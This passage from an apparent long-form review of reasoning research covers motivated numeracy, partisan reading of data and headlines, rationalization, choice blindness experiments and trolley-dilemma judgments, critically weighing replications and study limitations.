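People who used the cream were less likely to improve. Of the 298 who used it, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who didn't. The groups differ in size, so a person has to compare rates. Someone who looks only at the counts may conclude that the cream works, because 223 users got better, which is far more than the 75 users who didn't and also more than the 107 non-users who did. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column labels switched, so that the cream seemed harmful at first glance but the rates showed that users were more likely to improve.

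The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed how many cities had more crime a year later and how many had less. The researchers again switched the labels for some people, so the right answer was sometimes that cities with a ban did better and sometimes that they did worse.

Overall, 59% of participants misread their table. Participants also took a test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, which included the three CRT questions. Among the top tenth on this test, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun ban table correctly.

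Kahan and colleagues then compared partisans whose politics fitted the right answer about guns with those whose politics fitted the wrong one. The first group was about 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly at a numeracy score of three, and 45 points more likely at a score of seven. Liberals and conservatives did not differ meaningfully on the skin cream tables at either score. This pattern, in which people who are good with numbers are the most divided, became known as motivated numeracy.

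The proposed explanation is that numerate people use their skill selectively. Suppose a numerate liberal glances at the table and thinks it shows that gun bans reduce crime. She likes that answer and stops there, although it is wrong. If her first impression is instead that bans increase crime, she looks for a mistake, works out the rates and finds the right answer. So even on this account, thinking the problem through made people more accurate, and the errors came from stopping early at an answer they liked.

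The result was also imprecise. The gap grew by 20 points between the lower and the higher score, with a margin of error of 16 points. The researchers measured numeracy but didn't vary how long people thought. Numerate people differ from others in many ways, including what they already know about gun control, and those differences may explain the result.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), but researchers describe the result differently. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the replication, say that it did not reproduce the finding about numerate people. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand list the replication among the studies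 with mixed results. By their count, one independent team had reproduced the effect, in Australia, while six had failed and three had found mixed results.

Defenders of the effect had reasons to discount the failed replications. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a post on the website of Kahan's research group, questioned whether one early failure was a convincing replication, since that study mainly tested a way to reduce bias. Kahan also argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers don't represent ordinary Americans.

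Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this second objection. They tested 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was good enough. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers as the original study.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped almost equally whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome, with coefficients linking it to accuracy of 0.111 and 0.110. On gun control, the original topic, politics made a difference of 19 points in the lower half of numeracy scores and 2 points in the upper half, opposite to the original pattern. That reversal was not statistically significant and could be chance, since there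 were fewer than 500 people per topic. Only the tax question showed a pattern like the original one, and that was not significant either.

This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment, because the sample was twice as large and the topics were more varied. People seem to read data more accurately when it favors their side, but there is little reason to think that skill with numbers makes this bias worse. The bias also doesn't appear on every divisive topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Americans read tables on subjects such as masks and vaccines, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever conclusion the data supported.

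Strömbäck and colleagues also tested the effect of time directly. They gave 1,211 Swedes tables about refugees, gender quotas and skin lotion. Half had a limit of 45 seconds per question and typically took 32. The rest had no limit and typically took 56 seconds. People who saw themselves as Swedes more than as world citizens were 14 percentage points less likely to read correctly a table showing that crime fell in places that took in refugees. People who valued equality in the labor market over free choice were 13 percentage points less likely to read correctly a table showing that companies with quotas did worse.

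Time pressure lowered accuracy by about 18 points on the refugee table and 8 on the quota table, but it had no statistically significant effect on the ideological gaps. Still, the estimated influence of ideology on the quota table was about half as strong under time pressure, as the motivated account predicts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that more time improves accuracy than that it has no effect on bias.

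The researchers also conclude that numeracy reduced bias about refugees and increased bias about quotas. The evidence for this is weak because neither interaction was statistically significant in their main regressions.

### Deliberating about news headlines

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used real headlines from social media, which are a more common way to learn about politics than tables of numbers. People answered twice, as in the experiments on the bat-and-ball problem. In the main study, 1,012 participants each saw 16 headlines, four for each combination of true or false and favorable to Democrats or Republicans, and said whether each headline accurately described a real event.

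About 600 of the participants first had to answer within 7 seconds, the average time another group had needed to read a headline, while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then answered again without these constraints. The others answered once, with no time limit.

Deliberation made people less likely to believe false headlines but had almost no effect on their belief in true ones. The estimates imply that if 30% of people believed a false headline at first, about 23% would still believe it after deliberating. In a separate test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, people also told true headlines from false ones better after deliberating.

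People were more willing to believe headlines that suited their party, especially when the headlines were true, and this preference was as strong in their first answers as in their final ones. Bago and colleagues conclude that deliberation corrected mistakes without increasing partisan bias. The estimated change in bias was almost exactly zero. But for false headlines the initial bias was small, and the confidence interval is wide enough that deliberation could have nearly removed it or made it considerably larger.

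The comparison with people who answered only once is stronger evidence against the motivated account. Hurried people believed fewer of the true headlines that suited the other party, but hurrying did not affect their belief in true headlines that suited their own. If people used deliberation mainly to dismiss unwelcome news, those with more time should have rejected more of the true headlines that suited the other party, but they accepted more of them.

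On headlines that favored the other party, people who had to answer quickly first gave somewhat less accurate final answers than people who answered only once. Having to give the quick answer may have made their final answers worse, so the two-response experiment may understate how much deliberation helps people judge such headlines.

The participants were online volunteers, and few of them believed the false headlines even when hurried. People who regularly share such stories might use the extra time differently. Deliberation is also more likely to help with blatantly false headlines, because ordinary readers often know enough to see what is wrong with them.

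### Different beliefs or different loyalties?

Two people can judge the same evidence differently without any wish to protect their side. Suppose a report says that gun bans reduce crime. Ann was already 90% sure of this, while Bob thought there was only a 10% chance that it was true. Neither knows the report's author, and both think there is a 50% chance that the author is reliable and always gets the answer right, and a 50% chance that the author is only guessing. By Bayes' rule,

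P(reliable, given the report) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.25)

where p is the person's earlier belief that bans reduce crime. The 0.25 is the 50% chance that the author is guessing multiplied by the 50% chance that a guess would favor bans. After reading the report, Ann should be 64% sure that the author is reliable and Bob only 17% sure.

If an experimenter asked Ann and Bob to rate the report, their ratings would look like partisan bias, although both reasoned correctly from what they believed. After reading it, Ann's confidence that bans work rises from 90% to 96% and Bob's from 10% to 25%, which narrows the gap between them from 80 points to 71. So people who rate the same evidence differently aren't always polarizing.

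Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that the standard experiments change other things along with political motivation. A participant may find the claim that gun bans increase crime less welcome than the claim that they reduce it, but also less plausible.

The objection is weaker for the tables, because the correct reading of the numbers doesn't depend on a person's beliefs about guns. But someone who can't work out the rates may fall back on those beliefs. In their own experiment with 1,000 people, Yu and Opfer found no motivated numeracy when they grouped participants by political identity, but they did find it when they grouped them by their prior views on gun control.

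*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), also by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, reports three studies in which the same distinction matters. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence after the researchers accounted for participants' earlier beliefs. This effect was no stronger among sophisticated thinkers, but sophistication did seem to strengthen the influence of earlier beliefs.

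Those studies compared different people, whereas *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) varied how much people could deliberate. Participants rated how far they agreed with six arguments, three for and three against the view that humans are warming the climate. One group had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a dot pattern, while the other had no constraints. The researchers also asked about people's existing views on climate change, which don't always follow party. In a survey they cite, 53% of conservative Republicans said human activity contributes to warming at least to some degree, while 8% of moderate Democrats said it does not.

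People who could deliberate freely judged the arguments more in line with their existing views on climate change, which widened the difference between believers and skeptics. Once the researchers controlled for those views, deliberation did not increase the influence of party. This result fits neither the lazy nor the motivated account in its simplest form. The motivated account would suggest a wider difference, but it apparently came from those views and not from party loyalty.

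That may be a sensible way to judge a technical argument that one can't check. But it means a person who starts with false beliefs can think carefully and honestly and become more convinced by a bad argument. People mostly knew enough to recognize the false headlines, but some people's background beliefs about climate change were mistaken.

Accounting for earlier beliefs may also hide some motivated reasoning, because party loyalty may have shaped those beliefs over many years. A better test would give people a loyalty unrelated to what they know. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski did this in two experiments with a total of 1,411 US adults, reported in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026).

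The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes one such experiment. Participants took a fake personality test that supposedly placed them on Team Spain or Team Greece, but the researchers assigned them at random. Participants then judged statements such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Members of each team needed less convincing to accept a statement that favored their team, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

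People can favor their own side even when they have only just joined it and know no more about it than anyone else. This is good evidence against the claim that partisan bias is only a difference in knowledge. But the reported comparison was between teams, not between people who thought for longer and shorter times, so it doesn't show that deliberation makes the bias worse.

### Polarization by thought alone

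In the climate experiment, people deliberated about an argument they had just read. Attitudes can also change when people think without receiving any new information. In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that merely thinking about a person or an issue for a while tends to push a mildly favorable or unfavorable attitude further in the same direction.

In a 1973 experiment, Sadler and Tesser gave people a likeable or dislikeable partner, had them either think about the partner or do something distracting, and then asked them to list their thoughts. Those who had thought about the partner listed more thoughts that agreed with their first impression than the distracted group did, but no fewer that disagreed with it. Suppose someone has three favorable thoughts about a new neighbor and two unfavorable ones, so that 60% are favorable. If a few minutes of thinking add four favorable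 thoughts and no unfavorable ones, the share rises to 78%, even though the person has learned nothing new about the neighbor.

Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, call this growing supply of agreeable thoughts the traditional explanation. They explore whether time also changes how people regard the thoughts they already have. A person who becomes more confident in those thoughts could hold a stronger attitude without adding new ones. Motivation may also play a part. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2022), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, connect the effect to the attitudes people would like to have.

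Tormala and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated the effect repeatedly, so it has better support than the jam and poster experiments. But unlike verbal overshadowing, it appears to have no large preregistered replication of the original experiments, so it may be smaller than the first results suggest.

A more extreme attitude can be more accurate. Someone who faintly but correctly suspects that a neighbor is dishonest gets closer to the truth by becoming surer. But the extra certainty doesn't depend on whether the first impression was right, and it would have misled anyone who took it as a sign that they were getting closer to the truth.

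In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took more moderate positions after trying to explain, step by step, how a policy works, apparently because they noticed how little they understood. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three failed preregistered attempts to repeat these findings, with 306, 405 and 343 people.

### What people want from their thinking

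*Cure or curse?* (Hutmacher, Altenmüller and Winter, 2025) reviews this dispute and suggests that both accounts may be right in different situations. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Deliberation makes people work harder toward whichever goal is stronger at the time. For example, a voter who wants to know whether a policy works will use the effort to correct a hasty impression, while one whose group feels under attack will use it to find better objections to unwelcome evidence.

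This is plausible and could explain why studies disagree. But it could also explain almost any result if researchers infer people's goals from their answers. When deliberation helps, they can say that people wanted to be accurate, and when it hurts, that they wanted to defend their side. A real test has to vary how much people deliberate and set their goals in advance, for example by paying some people for correct answers and having others write about what makes their group distinctive. Hutmacher and colleagues knew of no study that had done all of this properly. They added that it would be difficult, because telling people to be accurate probably also makes them think harder.

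They also warn that the existing studies measure different things. Some treat numeracy as a sign of deliberation, while others use the CRT or scientific knowledge. Many studies found no clear effect of deliberation in either direction.

People may also rely on their politics because the right answer is too hard to find. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested this by showing people a table on whether German towns that allowed Muslim prayer rooms had higher or lower support for Islamic extremism. As in the gun experiment, people were more accurate when the right answer suited their ideology. They then saw the same table again with some help.

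In the first experiment, the researchers explained to 974 UK residents how to calculate the rates, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, they added the percentages to the table, as if the skin cream table had shown 75% and 84% next to the counts, and the bias fell substantially. A second look can't explain the large drop, because people in the first experiment also got a second look and changed much less.

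Many people seem to have used their politics in place of a calculation they couldn't or wouldn't do. If they had been determined to protect their side, they could have misread the percentages too. More time would help these people only if they knew how to do the calculation and were willing to do it, much as with the rules of probability.

Making the data easier to read doesn't always reduce bias, though. When Yu and Opfer showed the counts as colored segments on number lines instead of in tables, accuracy was 75% higher. It improved whether the data supported people's politics, contradicted them or had nothing to do with them, so the number lines seem to have helped with the arithmetic but not particularly with accepting unwelcome results.

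## Reasons after the fact: rationalization and choice blindness

Partisans who misread a table may want to reach a particular conclusion. But people also give reasons for judgments in which they have no stake, such as which of two faces is more attractive, and those reasons may have had nothing to do with how they reached the judgment. Psychologists call this rationalization. If people who keep thinking can find convincing reasons for almost any answer, finding them is weak evidence that the answer is right.

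### Reasons that miss the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgments and instead name a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

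On a milder reading of the experiment, a shopper who worked from left to right may really have felt that the last pair was the softest. Her reason would then be true of what she felt, even if the order explains why she felt it. The evidence is also a pattern across the whole group. Some shoppers would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay, so we can't tell which individuals were wrong about why they chose it.

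Wason and Evans (1975), in *Dual Processes in Reasoning?*, found that people's reasons changed to fit the rule while their choices stayed the same across two versions of the selection task, the puzzle with cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. With the usual rule, that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side, many people wrongly choose A and 4. If the rule is that a card with a vowel does not have an even number on the other side, A and 4 are the right cards. People tend to choose them in both cases, apparently because both rules mention vowels and even numbers. When the rule contained "not", they explained that they were trying to prove it false, which is the correct principle. When it didn't, many chose the same kinds of cards but explained that they were trying to prove it true.

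In a follow-up the next year, Evans and Wason gave people a supposed solution to the task and asked them to justify it. People given a wrong solution found reasons for it and were about as confident in those reasons as people given the right solution were in theirs.

### Reasoning as a way to persuade

Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* that the ability to reason evolved mainly for arguing with other people. People learn much from what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners need a way to decide what to accept. A speaker they don't fully trust can offer reasons for them to check. On this theory, speakers should mostly look for reasons on their own side and stop at the first one that seems good enough, since the listener will object if it isn't. Listeners should be more demanding. A person who reasons alone has no one to object, so they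 tend to become surer of what they already thought.

The theory predicts that people should reason much better in groups where members disagree. In one experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, 9% of students who worked alone solved the selection task, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the task alone, only about 40% of such groups would include someone who could, so discussion seems to have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

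*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people are harder on other people's arguments than on their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. Later they evaluated arguments that supposedly came from someone else, but one was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when their original answer had been wrong. So these people could have found the flaw in their own argument, but they looked for it only when they thought the argument was someone else's.

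These findings are good evidence that people evaluate arguments better than they produce them. They are weaker evidence about why reasoning evolved, because it could have evolved for solitary problem-solving and still benefit from criticism. The selection task also has an answer that one person can demonstrate to another, unlike many questions that groups discuss.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization Is Rational*, defends rationalization. People often act from habit, instinct or social norms, which may contain useful information that nobody has put into words. For example, a woman may have always washed her hands before meals because her family did. If someone asks her why, she may say that dirt can make people ill. That belief didn't cause her habit, but it is true, and she can also use it when she cleans a wound. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction because it describes reasoning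 that never took place, yet it can improve the person's later reasoning.

The benefit depends on whether the habit was good. If her family had avoided doctors, she could have invented an equally neat explanation and ended up worse off. If a person justifies something they never did, the explanation may have no hidden information to recover.

### Swapping the chosen face

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but say that no experimental research program had followed it up. Their group at Lund University in Sweden had developed a method that can catch a particular person giving a false reason. Choice blindness is their term for a person's failure to notice that someone has secretly swapped what they chose.

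Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter holds up photographs of two women, and the participant points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the chosen one across the table, and the participant picks it up and explains the choice. On some trials, though, the experimenter has hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He slides the hidden card across and covers the original with his sleeve, so the participant picks up the face they rejected. The photograph is out of sight for about two seconds.

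Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped their choice in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. Participants showed signs of noticing only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they identified in an interview afterward raised the figure to no more than 26%. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone swapped their choices in an experiment like this.

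The researchers also varied how long people could look at the two faces before choosing. Participants who had five seconds noticed no more swaps than those who had two. Those with unlimited time noticed more, but even when the faces were less similar, they caught at most 27% of swaps at the time. The extra time didn't change which faces people preferred. It probably improved their memory of the face they had picked rather than their judgment.

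Raters who didn't know which faces had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for a swapped face and the reasons they gave for a face they had chosen. Some of the reasons for swapped faces must have been invented, as when someone who had picked a blond woman praises the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others can only have come from the original choice, as when someone says they liked the smile of a woman who isn't smiling.

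Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, the similarity between invented reasons and the reasons people give for their real choices casts doubt on the latter too. That goes further than the evidence, because a true reason can sound like an invented one. The similarity shows only that listeners can't tell them apart, so a fluent and confident explanation is poor evidence that the speaker knows why they made a choice.

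### Jam, moral opinions and pensions

Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so the Lund group moved on to other kinds of choices. For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a supermarket stall and asked 180 shoppers to choose between two jams and between two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle. After a shopper tried a sample, an experimenter secretly turned the jar upside down, so when shoppers tasted or smelled their favorite again, they got the one they had rejected.

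Shoppers caught about 14% of the swaps at once. The total rises to about a third if it includes shoppers who claimed afterward to have noticed and those who said only that the second sample seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter. Even with cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, shoppers caught less than half of the swaps by any measure. Half of the shoppers expected to take their chosen product home, but this didn't make them better at catching swaps. With tea, they caught fewer (20%) than shoppers who expected no gift (46%).

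Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the veil of morality*. People rated statements in a survey on a clipboard, and a hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two of them. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email might find their rating beside a statement that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked people to explain their views, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

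Pension choices are better suited to studying how people explain their decisions, because investment funds differ in ways that are easy to name. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) asked 98 people to build pension portfolios from lists of funds with different levels of risk. Each person built up to five portfolios, and in two of them the researchers replaced one fund before showing the portfolio on a screen. Participants caught between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps, depending on how one treats people who caught the first swap and so never saw the second.

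For 62% of the missed swaps, people's explanations described the fund they had originally chosen. Only 20% of explanations contained details that contradicted the original choice. For example, one participant who had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds talked about the boom in Asia. Most participants seem to have remembered their reasons well enough but failed to check them against the screen. This counts against the view that people usually invent their reasons on the spot, at least when they have spent several minutes on a choice.

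Participants spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each portfolio, and their chance of catching a swap was about 4 percentage points higher for each additional minute. Participants chose how long to take, so the slower ones may have caught more swaps because they were more careful or more interested. Swaps were also harder to catch in portfolios with more funds.

People also seem less likely to object to a switched choice after a delay. In *'This Is the Person You Selected'*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) showed people films of staged crimes and asked them to pick out the people they had seen. Between 32% and 35% of participants failed to object when the researchers presented a different face straight afterward, compared with 68% when the researchers waited 48 hours. Sagana and colleagues also describe a real case in which a witness picked number six from a lineup and the official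 wrote down number seven, the suspect. The official read the statement back, and neither the witness nor a lawyer in the room objected. The defendant's lawyer discovered the mistake two years later, while preparing an appeal.

### Coming to prefer what one has defended

If people defend a choice they didn't make, they may come to like it. The Lund group reported that participants later gave higher ratings to the faces they had been led to believe they chose. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) points out a flaw in those experiments. Right after each choice, participants always rated the supposedly chosen face first, so anyone who tended to give the first face a higher rating would have seemed to change their mind.

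Taya and colleagues fixed this by having 32 people in Singapore rate all the faces in random order after they had finished choosing. Participants noticed 17% of the swaps at the time. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher they rated the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected. It covers the 25 people who also rated the faces about two weeks later.

| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
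|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| They explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| They explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining a real choice strengthened the original preference, and explaining a swapped one weakened it. These differences were gone two weeks later. Participants had seen the face again as well as giving reasons for choosing it, so we can't be sure that the reasons caused the change. But if they did, giving reasons can temporarily strengthen a preference without making it more accurate, since it did so even when people hadn't made the choice they were explaining.

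Changes in political opinions may last longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) reversed some of people's survey answers in two experiments (140 and 232 participants). Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to argue for them. A week later, both groups' opinions had shifted toward the false answers, considerably more so among those who had argued for them. This comparison is more informative than the one with faces, because both groups saw the false answers and only one gave reasons.

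Thinking for longer might not help someone in this position. A person who believes they hold a view and uses the time to find arguments for it will probably end up holding it more firmly.

### Did people notice and say nothing?

All of these results depend on people speaking up when they notice a swap. Critics suggested early on that some participants might notice and keep quiet. Hall and colleagues replied that in the jam experiment they had revealed the trick before asking shoppers whether they had noticed it, which should have encouraged shoppers to say they had, and that many seemed truly surprised. Shoppers who missed a swap were also about as confident in their choice as those who had received the right jam. The confidence argument is weak, because someone who is too polite to mention a mix-up may also be too polite to give a low confidence rating.

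Taya and colleagues found some sign that people notice swaps without saying so at the time. During the task, 12 of their 32 participants reported a swap. Another 12 described the swaps as a problem when asked on a form afterward whether anything had gone wrong.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), from the University of Tübingen, reports the most direct test. In its first experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of color photographs on a computer and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. Each person made 30 choices, and the computer swapped eight of them. After each of these choices, the participant looked at a single photograph for five seconds and then explained why they had chosen it. During the five seconds, a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. In the second experiment, 23 people chose between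 black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in the original research.

At the end, the researchers explained the trick, showed people all 30 pairs and asked them to mark the ones with a swap.

| | Color photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that people marked at the end | 83% (115 of 138) | 29% (20 of 68) |
| Reported swaps that people marked at the end | 86% | 53% |
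| Other pairs that people marked by mistake | 3% | 9% |

With color photographs, people marked the swaps they had not reported almost as often as those they had. Ten of the 41 participants had reported no swaps during the experiment, yet on average they correctly marked 6.7 of their eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. These eight were therefore rationalizing, but at least some knew it and were trying to cooperate.

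The result for faces looks much weaker, but people also failed to mark nearly half of the face swaps they had reported, so they must have forgotten many that they had noticed. We can make a rough correction by assuming that people remember swaps they noticed but didn't report as well as those they reported, and that they mark unnoticed swaps as often as unaltered pairs. On those assumptions, they had noticed about half of the unreported face swaps and nearly all of the unreported photograph swaps.

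Participants' pupils also widened more on swapped trials than on unaltered ones, whether or not the person reported the swap. In the first experiment, the researchers could correctly guess from pupil size alone 65.5% of the time whether a photograph had been swapped, but they couldn't tell reported swaps from unreported ones better than chance.

### How far the challenge goes

The Tübingen researchers overstate their evidence when they call it conclusive. People marked the swaps only after learning about the trick. Someone who remembered explaining a picture of a lake, and now saw it beside one they clearly preferred, could infer that the computer had swapped them even if they hadn't noticed at the time. This can't explain everything, because 30 of the 41 people in the first experiment mentioned the swaps before they learned about the trick, but it could have inflated the 83% figure.

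Pupils also widen when people make an effort. In an eye-tracking study released in 2023, the Lund group found that pupils widened even on swaps that people didn't report, and concluded that participants were working harder without being aware of the swap. The Lund researchers also found wider pupils on reported swaps than on unreported ones, while the Tübingen researchers found no difference. That disagreement may reflect how little data there was. The first Tübingen experiment had usable pupil data for only 16 swaps that people neither reported nor marked, from 11 people. Pupils widened somewhat on those trials, but the difference from unaltered trials was not statistically significant. In the second experiment the difference was significant, which fits either unconscious effort or people noticing the swap and later forgetting that they had.

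It is also unclear how well the Tübingen findings apply to the experiments with card tricks and jam jars. The Tübingen experiments used only photographs and faces on a screen, and people may find it easier to suspect a computer error than to doubt a card they have just seen slide across a table. Participants also reported far more swaps than in the original experiment, partly because they saw eight instead of three and grew more suspicious. In the first Tübingen experiment, only 24% of participants reported the first swap. If the interview in the original experiment had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, it would have revealed only one further detection.

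When people judge whether they got the face they chose, they seem to check their own movement as well as the face. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement. In the card trick, the swapped card slides over from where the participant pointed, so the movement seems right, which may be part of why the trick works so well.

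Whether people speak up also depends on how much they trust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 53 students saw a fake error message on their computer partway through, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. With some students he seemed competent, and with others he admitted he didn't really know what to do. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of 24 students who had seen no error. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

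Two further experiments, one with 41 students and one with 442 people online, found the same pattern when people heard or read beforehand that the researchers were inexperienced. The effect again appeared on the first swap and then faded. In both experiments, people with doubts about the researchers also complained slightly more often about photographs that had not been swapped, which suggests that they needed less evidence to object, not only that they noticed more swaps. These experiments tested only doubts about competence, and people who suspect deliberate trickery may behave differently. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that explicit warnings led people to detect swaps sooner but not more often.

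Choice blindness probably includes swaps that people miss, swaps that they notice but attribute to their own mistake, and swaps that they accept because they hardly care. The original figure of 13% fairly measures how often people object, but it underestimates how often they notice. The Lund group itself wrote in 2005 that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the researchers had asked them to look. People also notice far more swaps when the choices mean something to them. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps, and adults caught almost all changes to their answers about whether they had broken rules, for example by cheating on an exam.

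Careful recall can also help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) had an interviewer guide some participants back through how they had made a choice. These participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without the interview. In this kind of reflection, people try to remember what they did instead of thinking up a justification for it.

### When deliberation improves the reasons

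Whether people notice a swap is weak evidence about whether more time helps them find good reasons for a choice they did make. Beauvais's experiments tested 300 people in total on problems such as the bat and ball. In two of the three tasks, people explained correct answers better after deliberating than after answering under time pressure. The researchers counted an explanation as sound if it referred to the right logical principle.

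Beauvais suggests that deliberation makes intuitions "cognitively transparent", meaning that people come to understand why their answer is right. Someone who senses that the ball costs 5 cents may need to work through the prices before they can explain the answer to others.

Another explanation is that some of the correct answers under time pressure were lucky guesses, which people couldn't justify. People who work out an answer step by step can also report those steps when asked. In that case, deliberation produced both the answer and the explanation, rather than revealing the basis of an earlier intuition. The comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

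Anyone can check an answer to a problem like the bat and ball, however the solver reached it, but preferences for faces or jams have no correct answer to check against. A sound explanation is therefore useful even if it is a rationalization, because it lets other people confirm the answer. When someone explains why they prefer a face, a listener can check only whether the reason fits the photograph, and in the swapping experiments many false reasons fit.

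## Moral judgments: reflection without an agreed right answer

A person can use arithmetic to convince a doubter that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 cents. No similar proof settles whether it is right to kill one person to save five, and people who know all the facts still disagree. Researchers therefore can't score moral judgments for accuracy and have to measure other things.

Researchers can test whether people change their verdicts when they think for longer, though a change may be for better or worse. They can also test whether verdicts become more consistent, so that a person treats two cases alike unless they differ in a morally important way. Other tests are whether reflection makes people less sensitive to features that nearly everyone considers irrelevant, such as which of two cases they read first, and whether people who reflect come to agree.

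People can pass all of these tests and still be wrong, as a society that unanimously approved of slavery would be. Failing a test can be more informative. If a person would approve of an act or condemn it depending on the order of the questions, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken.

### Greene's account and Haidt's

Many experiments use a story about a runaway trolley heading for five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can pull a lever to send the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, yet people are less willing to push the man than to pull the lever.

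*Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, by Gawronski, Ng and Dale, describes the most prominent explanation, the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process account. In this account, the idea of harming someone triggers an automatic emotional reaction against it, while deliberation weighs the good and bad consequences. A person on the footbridge first feels that pushing is wrong. They may then work out that pushing would save five people and kill one, but they approve of it only if this calculation overrides the feeling. With the lever, the feeling is weaker and easier to override. Philosophers call verdicts that favor the better outcome utilitarian, and verdicts that follow a rule such as "do not kill" deontological. If Greene is right, people who deliberate more should give more utilitarian verdicts.

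Greene also argues that utilitarian verdicts are better, because the emotional reaction depends on physical contact, which he considers morally irrelevant. But contact is not the only difference between the dilemmas. The man on the bridge dies as a means of stopping the trolley, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect. Many philosophers think this difference matters morally, a view known as the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, included a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, without anyone touching them. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated pushing 5.3 on average, the trapdoor 4.5 and the switch 3.7, so removing the contact closed only half of the gap between pushing and the switch.

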